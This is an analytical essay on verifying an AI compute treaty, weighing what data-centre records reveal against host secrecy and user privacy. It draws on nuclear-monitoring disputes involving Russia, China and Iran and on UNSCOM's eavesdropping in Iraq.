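| Record | What a treaty would learn | What a rival state would learn | What a competitor would learn | What the host's police would learn |
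|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Whether the site is busy enough for a large training run | Roughly how much computing the site does | How fully the company uses its chips | Almost nothing about individuals |
| Chip counts and locations | Whether any chips have disappeared | How much computing the state could mobilise, and where to strike it | How much the company has invested | Who owns the chips |
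| Network volumes | Whether chips exchange enough data to train together | Which sites work together | How fast demand for a service is growing | When a customer is active, if the records separate customers |
| Camera images | Whether anyone has moved chips or cables | The layout and the guards' routine | Cooling and wiring designs | Which staff came and went |
| Workload logs | The size and length of each run | Which sites do military work, and when | The pace of the company's experiments | Which customer ran what, and when |
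| Training code | Whether a run used permitted methods | How to train better models | The company's methods | Little, unless the company is a suspect |
| Model weights | Whether the declared model is the real one, and what it can do | A model it can run itself | The company's product | Little about most people |
| Users' requests | Whether the declared answers account for the chips' time | What foreign officials and firms are working on | What customers want | What particular people asked, and when |

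Of a data centre's records, power readings are the most like seismic readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A meter would show that steady load, but a climate simulation can produce a similar one, and no published study measures how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. Outsiders can also detect a data centre's heat with infrared cameras, so a host state that shares its total power use reveals little that a capable rival could not estimate.

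Chip counts are harder to obtain from outside and more useful to a rival military. Treaty monitors mainly need to confirm that the declared chips are still where they should be. Under one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip responds to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. This might reveal only the chip's general location, which could be enough to show that nobody had smuggled it abroad but not enough to target it with a missile. Inspectors who counted the chips in person would know the exact building.

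Network traffic volumes help distinguish training from other work, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a chatbot's answers contain. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to physically limit training. Chips would be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that could carry text but would be too slow for training across groups. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. But progress in distributed training is weakening this method. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

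A camera that monitors the racks for missing chips also films technicians, guards and any label that faces the lens. Treaty inspectors mostly need to know whether chips leave the building, so they could record less of this by pointing the cameras at the doors instead.

Some of the evidence a treaty needs from workload logs is also information the host wants to hide. Cloud companies already record much of this information for billing, including which chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. In research that Ansari cites, software using signals such as power and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on workloads designed to deceive it. The logs could therefore expose an honest host more than a cheat, because the honest host has no reason to disguise what its chips are doing.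 In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security.

Training code and model weights would give treaty verifiers much better evidence of how a company trained a model. In a method called proof-of-learning, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which training data it used in between, so that a verifier can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. But these copies are the company's product. Code is easier to leak than weights because it is much smaller. A large model may take up terabytes, whereas Baker and colleagues warn that an output of only kilobytes could leak an algorithm. Strictly limiting how much data a checking facility can send out would therefore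 protect a model's weights better than its algorithms.

Of all data-centre records, users' requests could reveal the most beyond what a treaty needs. Their only use under the treaty is to confirm that the chips were answering questions and not secretly training a model. But according to Baker and colleagues, the requests might also contain medical records or classified intelligence.

Records that are harmless on their own may reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley points out that a series of bare compliance certificates may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains. It can also reanalyse old files with better software, so a host that hands over its meter readings has to consider what they could reveal years later. Kitov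 found signs of mine blasts in old test-ban recordings, and a similar search of ten years of power readings might find a military programme.

### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Fear of such leaks can prevent a treaty altogether. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible.

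In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other tries to detect it. If we leave out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal when:

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here t is the chance that monitoring detects an unfinished secret effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k is the effort's cost. G is what the state would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, so it is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

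Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4, so monitoring has to detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If G rises to 80, it has to detect two-thirds. AI would probably raise the required share, because a banned run could finish within months and governments may expect a lead in AI to be decisive. For a high chance of detection, a treaty would have to cover logs as well as power meters, and perhaps code. Daley adds that a state that expected to win a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

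How much monitoring is safe depends on what other secrets are in the same place. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to target him. Iraq had reason to fear this, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A data centre that serves both an army and the public would put its host in a similar position, because inspectors looking for a banned training run might find military work.

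Monitoring can also expose weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing this. A state with fewer working chips than its rivals believe would have the same reason to keep the number secret.

Better design can reduce the conflict between proof and security. In the talks on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. American negotiators later proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the other missiles made there. A checking facility for AI that reported only pass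 or fail would work in much the same way.

Coe and Vaynman's cases support their theory, but governments also disagree about how much proof is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. Opponents of an AI treaty could cite any protection for the host's secrets as evidence that the treaty was unverifiable, and demand more access. The host would then have more reason to fear spying.

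According to Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state complied, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A foreign custodian could in principle achieve this by keeping the secrets to itself and passing on only its verdict. Both sides would have to trust the custodian to report cheating and keep out spies. Daley wants a design that relies less on trust, in which the host can check what the instruments collected and what the custodian kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that this could be done for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

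A treaty's rules also determine how much its verifier needs to know. A limit on how many AI chips a country or company may own would be fairly close to the seismic case. Baker and colleagues explain that the verifier would need only declarations of ownership and a way to detect hidden clusters, because it would not matter what the chips were doing. Verifying a limit on training runs usually requires workload logs or something equally revealing, which many hosts would regard as secret.

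### What hosts keep under the three treaties

Users may have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one. Foreign custody would protect them only if the host state could not reach data sent abroad, and in the three existing arrangements it mostly can.

Under the test-ban treaty, the host operates the station, may route its readings through a national data centre and has access to everything in the Vienna archive. Under Open Skies, the photographed state receives its own copy of the images. States that host nuclear facilities keep the accounts they use to prepare their reports to the IAEA. In all three cases, a copy held abroad makes it harder for the host to falsify the record, but the host can still read its own data.

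Images from the IAEA's cameras at nuclear plants come closest to an exception. In 2016 the agency reported that its cameras and other sensors collected encrypted data, which was either sent to the agency in real time or kept at the plant for inspectors to review. The model agreements do not entitle the host to copies of the images, so it may have recordings on its territory that it cannot read. The cameras can keep recording when communications fail, as they did after the data link from Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhya plant failed on 30 May 2022. When the link returned on 12 June, the agency began to download the missing images, Modern Power Systems reported.

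The exception is only partial, because the host and the agency can agree to share data, and an operator can usually point its own camera at the same fuel pool. The encryption also never served to protect citizens, who have little privacy at stake in pictures of used fuel. Hosts have therefore accepted the encryption of images of things they can see for themselves. A government that wanted to read what its citizens asked a chatbot would be making a much bigger concession if it let those records be encrypted.

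### A store within reach of the police

Keeping the data in the host state and sending only hashes abroad better protects the operator's secrets from foreigners, but may leave its users more exposed to their own police. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed works only if the operator stores everything the hashes cover for as long as the agreement requires. A nervous company might keep the data much longer so that it could still prove its compliance.

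The operator could read this store because it would keep the keys to any traffic still encrypted inside the data centre. The hashes do not cover connection details such as port numbers, so the operator does not need to store those for the treaty. But people often identify themselves in what they write, and a company may be able to match a request to a customer's account.

A treaty that required AI companies to store all traffic would create some records that would not otherwise exist. According to Baker and colleagues, some prominent companies let customers choose to have no data retained, and such a treaty would end that option. Cost would not be an obstacle, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it.

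The size of the archive would not protect users either. Most of the 1,260 petabytes a year that Cankaya and colleagues estimate is packaging around the tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, the text alone would take up about 25 petabytes. It would fit on around 900 large disks instead of 45,000, although the users' requests would need more space. Police could search the text for one person's name, or have an AI model find everyone who had asked about a banned book.

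Hashes held abroad could even make the archive more useful in court. If a record matched the hash that a foreign verifier had received at the time, the user could hardly claim that the police had altered it later. The hashes would also help a defendant whose records the police had doctored, because the altered records would not match.

A government can usually order a company to start recording a suspect. With a treaty archive, it could also see what people had written before anyone suspected them, and it could blame an international obligation for the archive's existence. Foreign custody of the hashes would not prevent this.

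### Making the store smaller

The surest way to protect users' requests is not to record them. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty restricting only certain kinds of AI development would not need to check exactly what chips did when used for other purposes. It could be enough to establish how much computing went into development, for example by locking some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. The operator would then not have to store what users asked, but this approach would depend on physical limits that better methods of distributed training could overcome.

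If the treaty did need users' requests, it could exempt customers with small amounts of data and let them declare that their use complied. A large fraud would then require so many customers to collude that it would be hard to keep secret. But small customers might not notice if the operator served them a somewhat smaller model than it had declared, which would free computing power for hidden work. The verifier would also have to check the identities of a sample of customers to confirm that they were small, which would create a new set of personal records.

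Deleting data quickly would also limit what a police raid could yield, since a week's traffic is about 2% of a year's. Blind sampling, in which the verifier picks some hashes and the operator keeps only the data behind them, would reduce the stored data much further. If each hash covers 150 tokens, the gateway would produce about 3.5 trillion hashes a month on Cankaya and colleagues' figures for 100,000 chips. If the verifier picked 3,200 of them, the chance that the operator had to keep a given 500-token answer would be less than one in two million, even if each token fell under a different hash.

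Under either method, nobody can prove that an operator has deleted every copy. A government could also legally require companies to keep what the treaty allowed them to delete. Storing requests in the user's own country may satisfy laws on data exports, but it protects the user only from foreign governments.

The operator could protect the remaining records by encrypting them so that only a custodian in another country could unlock them, which the custodian would do only for a check. Police who seized the disks could not read them without the custodian's help. The agency's encrypted camera images work similarly, but a camera can encrypt a picture before the host sees it, whereas an AI model has to process a request in unencrypted form to answer it. A government could order the operator to copy requests at that point, and the custodian might never find out. Holding the keys abroad would therefore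 protect old records from a government that became repressive later, but would do little against one that was already copying requests.

The host would object that a foreign intelligence service that stole both the disks and the key could read everything, and that an honest operator could not answer a challenge if the custodian lost the key or refused to use it. The treaty could require two keys, one held by the custodian and one by the operator, so that neither could read the records alone. That would make theft harder, but losing either key would still make the records unreadable. A host might accept these risks for a small random sample, but it would have much less reason to accept them for a complete archive of its citizens' questions.

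## Whether host states hand over data that harm them

A legal right to data is hard to enforce while the host controls the sensor and the communications link out of the country. In three disputes since 2018, hosts interrupted data that might have embarrassed them or that they could use in bargaining. Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting after a nuclear accident, Chinese stations stopped for months, and Iran kept the recordings from the IAEA's cameras. Each government gave an explanation. Because all three cases led to disputes, they are weak evidence of how often hosts withhold data, but they are useful for learning what a custodian can do when it happens.

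### Russia: silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, concluded from satellite images and ship tracking that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

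Two days later the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the closest to the site, stopped sending data to the CTBTO in Vienna. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that two more stopped on 13 August. The true total was probably five, since Webb found that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still transmitting that day. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) also counted five outages.

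Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing was "not binding", since the test-ban treaty is not in force. Ryabkov's statement made the technical explanation harder to believe, although both could be true.

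Russia had a motive to withhold the data. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* reports that the Defence Ministry both carried out the missile test and runs the monitoring stations. The mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can show whether a reactor, a bomb or an atomic battery released them, and sometimes how the device was built. The timing was also suspicious. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) describes a simulation, published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, in which particles from the blast would have reached Dubna and Kirov shortly after the stations there went offline. The two stations that kept working, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the cloud's path.

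Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calculated the odds of a coincidence. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, summarised the result: it was "extraordinarily unlikely" that five stations would independently go quiet within days of one another, and even less likely just after a nearby radiological accident. A rough calculation with different figures shows why. Suppose that each of the seven stations is out of contact 3.4% of the time, the average for the CTBTO's communications network in 2025, and that the outages are unrelated. The chance that at least five are out at any given moment is:

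21 × 0.034⁵ × 0.966² + 7 × 0.034⁶ × 0.966 + 0.034⁷ ≈ 0.0000009

The chance of five separate accidents is about one in a million, but a single fault, such as a failure at a shared relay, could have affected several stations. A shared fault would normally have silenced the stations together, however, and these dropped out on at least two different dates. Deliberate withholding is more likely, though nobody has proved it.

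Some of the missing data did arrive. On 20 August Zerbo announced that the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling", or sending readings from the outage, so they must have recorded at least some data while they were out of contact. Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected when Meduza published its analysis, and it is unclear from news reports that month whether they ever sent their missing readings.

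Other instruments partly filled the gap. Four of the network's stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Barents Observer. The Fiji Times quoted Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute as saying that the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". That was true of the explosion, but foreign stations were less well placed to identify the device. A Norwegian station outside the network found raised radiation, but the wind was blowing away from Norway. The best-placed foreign stations were in Mongolia and northern China, and the CTBTO did not publish what they recorded. Russia's weather service eventually announced that it had found four isotopes in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. According to Pollack, the isotopes confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else.

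### China: blocked data or an unfinished contract

On 15 April 2020 the US State Department published a summary of its yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. One of its complaints was that China was "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations to the international centre (quoted in *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing*, The Diplomat, 2020). The department said that this lack of openness, together with activity at the Lop Nur test site, raised concerns about whether China was refraining from all nuclear tests, including very small ones. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegations groundless the next day (Tate, Janes, 2020).

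The CTBTO's secretariat confirmed the interruption but explained it differently. Its spokeswoman said in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* that all certified Chinese stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after they had completed testing and certification. The organisation was then negotiating contracts with the station operators for their work after certification. She said that the talks ended in August 2019, that all five certified stations resumed transmission, and that there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

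The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The stations were able to send data, since they later did, but they sent none until the contracts were settled. Washington could call that blocking, while the secretariat could regard it as an ordinary dispute over terms. The secretariat's explanation calls for some caution because it depends on the goodwill of hosts. But the secretariat gave dates that outsiders could check against the archive, whereas the American report referred readers with security clearance to classified intelligence, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

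The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* noted that the next year's American report did not repeat the charge about data. The gap in transmission does not explain the later dispute over an alleged test on 22 June 2020, because the stations had resumed transmitting ten months earlier. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the CTBTO's current head, Robert Floyd, attended a ceremony in Beijing in October 2025 for the certification of two more stations and praised China's work on them.

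The interruption probably made other countries' monitoring less precise but did not end it, since foreign stations were still recording. Recordings of past explosions at a known test site also help analysts recognise new ones there. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that comparing new signals with such recordings could detect underground explosions equivalent to a few tons of TNT or less.

### Iran: recordings held as a bargaining chip

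Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted more cameras and inspections than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop what it called "voluntary transparency measures" on the 23rd.

Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary compromise two days before the deadline. The agency could continue necessary monitoring for up to three months, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), but Iran would keep the recordings. The Associated Press reported Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif as saying that Iran had never provided live video, only recordings at daily and weekly intervals. Iran's nuclear organisation promised to hand over the new recordings after three months if Iran obtained relief from sanctions.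 Its head, Ali-Akbar Salehi, said in Press TV's *Iran to delete IAEA cameras' data if US sanctions not lifted* (2021) that it would otherwise delete them and take down the cameras.

When the three months ended, the speaker of Iran's parliament said the agency would not get the footage, but the government extended the arrangement by a month, according to The Iran Primer, a United States Institute of Peace website. The arrangement then lapsed in June without a formal replacement. In September the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and change its storage media, which would stay in Iran under seals from both the agency and Iran's nuclear organisation. Iran could still refuse to release the recordings, but it could not open or erase them without breaking a seal.

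The weakness of keeping the only copy on site became clear at a workshop in Karaj, where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran said a drone attack in June 2021 had damaged the IAEA's four cameras there, and it removed them. According to the Arms Control Association, one camera's storage unit was missing when inspectors examined the remains in September. Karimi and Debre reported in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that the nuclear chief portrayed the removal as a response to broken promises by the other parties to the deal. On 26 September Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop. In its report of that date (2021), the IAEA called this contrary to the agreement reached two weeks earlier. New cameras went in only in December.

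On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that the equipment installed under the 2015 deal would be removed. Over the next three days, IAEA inspectors removed 27 cameras and two automatic instruments, one measuring enrichment and the other the flow of heavy water, which some reactors use. The agency stored everything in Iran under IAEA seals. In its June report (2022), the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks.

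By September the gap in camera monitoring had lasted more than 12 weeks and would take much more work to repair. According to the IAEA's September report (2022), the agency would need Iran's own production records for the missing period, additional inspections, and a check that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even then it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. The recordings were still under seal, so Iran had not carried out its threat to erase them, but they had lost much of their value because nobody could connect them to what happened after the cameras were removed.

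In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its Board that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about several parts of Iran's nuclear programme. The agency had kept inspecting the enrichment plants, so it lost track of Iran's uranium much later than it lost track of the equipment.

| What the agency checked | Last verified before the June 2025 attacks | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | Gap cannot be closed |
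| Heavy water production | February 2021 | Gap cannot be closed |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | Gap cannot be closed |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Late May 2025 | No access since the attacks |
| Enriched uranium stocks | Mid-May 2025 | No verification at the bombed plants |

The first three gaps matter because Iran could in principle equip a secret plant with centrifuges that nobody had counted.

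### From missing recordings to suspended cooperation

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Its head, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, under any circumstances. This time Iran could not describe the monitoring as voluntary, because the agreement required it.

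Some cooperation resumed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and Iran counted 11 inspections between late August and early November, all at facilities the attacks had not hit. Further access depended on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. But Iran had not reported what had happened to the uranium at the bombed plants, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recorded that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about it. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

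The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. When it returned in June, it visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It had no information from Iran about any other declared facility. Its last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg at up to 60%, dated from the first day of the 2025 attacks. Commercial satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not show whether it was still inside.

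The position had barely changed by November. The agency inspected Bushehr again in September, but Iran said that talks on wider monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also questioned whether the agency could keep information confidential. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

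Iran's argument has some force. The attacks ended the inspections, and a precise account of where the uranium is could help someone bomb it. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in Iraq, where inspections could have exposed Saddam Hussein to attack. But a government that has diverted uranium can also cite fear of attack to justify its silence, and the agency cannot tell from outside whether that fear is the real reason. Fear of attack is a weaker excuse for keeping inspectors away from facilities whose locations are already known.

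### What made the difference

| Case | Duty to supply the data | What other sensors could show | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | None in force | The explosion, but little about the device | At least two stations sent missing readings late |
| China, 2018–2019 | None in force | Most tremors, with less precision | Transmission resumed in August 2019 |
| Iran, 2021–2022 | Commitments that Iran called voluntary | Almost nothing inside the workshops | Sealed in Iran, with some lost at Karaj |
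| Iran, since June 2025 | Binding safeguards agreement | Damage and traffic, but not the uranium | No checks at the bombed plants |

Host states did not always share more data when a treaty required it. China had no treaty duty to transmit and resumed transmitting after signing contracts, while Iran had a clear duty and withheld almost everything about most of its sites. This comparison is weak evidence against legal duties, because Iran's sites had been bombed and China's stations had not. Still, hosts seem to have cared more about what they could gain by withholding data than about whether withholding it was legal. Iran wanted sanctions relief and later protection from attack, and Russia probably wanted to hide a weapon's design.

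The law did determine what each custodian could say. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board formally found that Iran's earlier failures to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance. The CTBTO could not make such a finding about Russia, and Zerbo publicly thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation" when two stations resumed sending data.

Substitute sensors made more difference to what outsiders knew. A data centre would be most like the Iranian workshops in this respect. Inspectors cannot work out afterwards how many centrifuge parts left an unmonitored workshop, and used chips likewise keep no trace of a banned run.

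### Signing data and sending them at once

Digital signatures like those on test-ban data make late readings usable, including the ones that Peleduy and Bilibino sent after their outage. If each reading also has a serial number, the host cannot remove an hour of damaging readings without leaving a gap in the numbering. But signatures cannot recover readings that a host withholds or destroys, so they would not have helped with the missing storage unit at Karaj.

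This remedy would work well in a data centre, where power meters, cameras and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed could all sign and number their output. The verifier would have to supply or inspect the part that holds the key, and would still need to guard against doctored inputs.

Transmitting monitoring data immediately limits what a host state can later withhold. The cameras in Iran did not transmit to Vienna, as IranWire explained, so Iran could bargain with months of recordings. With immediate transmission, it could have withheld only future data. But Iran might then have cut the transmission in February 2021. The compromise kept the cameras running for another 15 months, and recordings under two seals are better than none, though less useful than a copy in Vienna.

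An AI treaty could combine both approaches by having the operator send hashes and power readings abroad at once and keep the sensitive records at home under two seals, with a second copy in another building in case of fire or attack. At a large site, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would produce 1.3 petabytes of hashes a year, or roughly 330 megabits a second, which an ordinary fibre connection can carry. The operator could still refuse to open the sealed store, as Iran did.

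### Overlapping sensors

Overlapping coverage from other stations made up best for missing data from China, because seismic waves cross borders. It worked less well for Russia, because airborne particles thin out and their path depends on the wind. Outside a data centre, the main substitutes for workload logs are heat and power readings, which do not show whether a job is permitted or banned.

Several instruments inside the building could still make false excuses less believable. If a power meter, a network gateway and a camera each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will be down together only one-millionth of the time. As with the Russian stations, these odds mean little if the instruments share a weak point such as a single cable, so each would need its own power supply and line out. Overlap inside the building protects well against accidents and selective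 outages, but not against a host that openly cuts every line.

### Treating silence as a breach

A rule that presumed a violation when data stopped would make withholding riskier for states, but it would have to leave time to rule out an ordinary outage. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) examines consultation and site visits as ways to clear up ambiguities under the test-ban treaty. Both take time, but a custodian of seismic data can usually wait. The China dispute also suggests that, as a simple precaution, the parties should settle the contracts for running each instrument before they certify it, so that nobody can mistake a quarrel over terms for a cover-up.

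Time is much shorter in a data centre. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of roughly enough for a bomb. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at about 32 chip-years of work (16 top-end chips for two years):

32 × 8,760 hours ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 2.8 hours

A site with 100,000 such chips could therefore reach the limit in about three hours without reporting data, or somewhat longer if the chips worked together less efficiently. A procedure that began with an exchange of letters would start after the run had finished.

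The most promising answer is for the treaty to require the operator to shut down any group of chips whose records have been missing for, say, half an hour, and to keep it off until the instruments are working again. A separate power meter could confirm the shutdown, and if that had failed too, an infrared image would show a large site cooling. The verifier would not need the missing logs, because idle chips cannot train a model. Nobody has tested such a rule at this scale, and a data centre that served hospitals or banks would need spare capacity elsewhere.

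Hosts would also want protection from false alarms, since a hostile verifier could force a rival's chips to stop by pretending that data had not arrived. The receiver could return a signed receipt for each batch, which would show both sides where the transfer had failed. If the verifier withheld receipts, the operator could show a neutral party the signed data it still had.

The rule would be weakest in a war. If a missile cut a cable, a government under attack would probably not switch off chips that its army was using, and it might not want a foreign body to know which sites were still running. An AI treaty would need to specify in advance what a host must report during a war and how soon inspectors could return. In Iran's case, the parties negotiated similar terms after the bombing, and their agreement lasted ten weeks.

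## Whether a foreign custodian can be trusted

A host that sends monitoring data abroad can lose control of them in four ways. Outsiders can steal the data, or a disloyal employee can pass them to a government. The custodian can lawfully show them to treaty members that the host distrusts. A member that received them properly can also use them for other purposes, such as choosing bombing targets. A measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others. Good security and honest staff, for example, don't help if the treaty entitles a rival to see the data. All of these problems arose in the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, except theft by outsiders, which no one has proved.

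### Iraq: inspectors who also listened

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM began without a formal budget, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that later replaced it. Governments lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and kept paying them. They also lent equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

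By the mid-1990s UNSCOM had concluded that the units guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding Iraqi weapons, and it decided to listen to their radios. The Washington Post described the operation on 8 January 1999, in an article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a message to a mailing list.

1. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US marine, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders.
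2. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, because UNSCOM could not decode them itself.
3. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic devices, which sent the intercepted messages by satellite to its National Security Agency (NSA). Time magazine reported that American military intelligence agents had entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff to hide them.
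4. The NSA passed partial transcripts to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy. Washington kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government.

UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything relevant to its work. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to examine the raw material at the NSA's headquarters.

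The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment. It said that UNSCOM had asked for help and that UN resolutions called for it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Officials described anything else they learned as a bonus. They conceded to Time that the devices had recorded details useful for tracking Saddam's guards and identifying possible bombing targets, but said that this had helped only moderately. Newspapers, citing sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, but Washington did not confirm this.

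A separate allegation remains unproven. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarises a second Washington Post report that said American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed images from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas supposedly intercepted Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House would not comment directly, and Butler, Ekeus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. Ritter also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the attempt. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* noted that he did not prove all his claims.

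Butler categorically denied that the United States had used UNSCOM for spying. BBC News reported in 2002 that his predecessor, Ekeus, had accused the United States of seeking information about where Saddam was and how his security services were organised. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA for most of the 1990s and later UNMOVIC, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that some UNSCOM inspectors came from intelligence services and "performed a sort of dual function". He did not know how often this happened but was certain that it had. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that France and Russia had also used inspectors as spies.

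Ekeus had approved the eavesdropping, and he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that it might produce information about Saddam as well as weapons. The part of this story that American officials admitted did not require a thief, and most of it did not require a disloyal employee. UNSCOM lost control because it needed another country's codebreakers to make sense of its own recordings. A custodian of AI records that depended on American or Chinese engineers to interpret training logs would be in a similar position.

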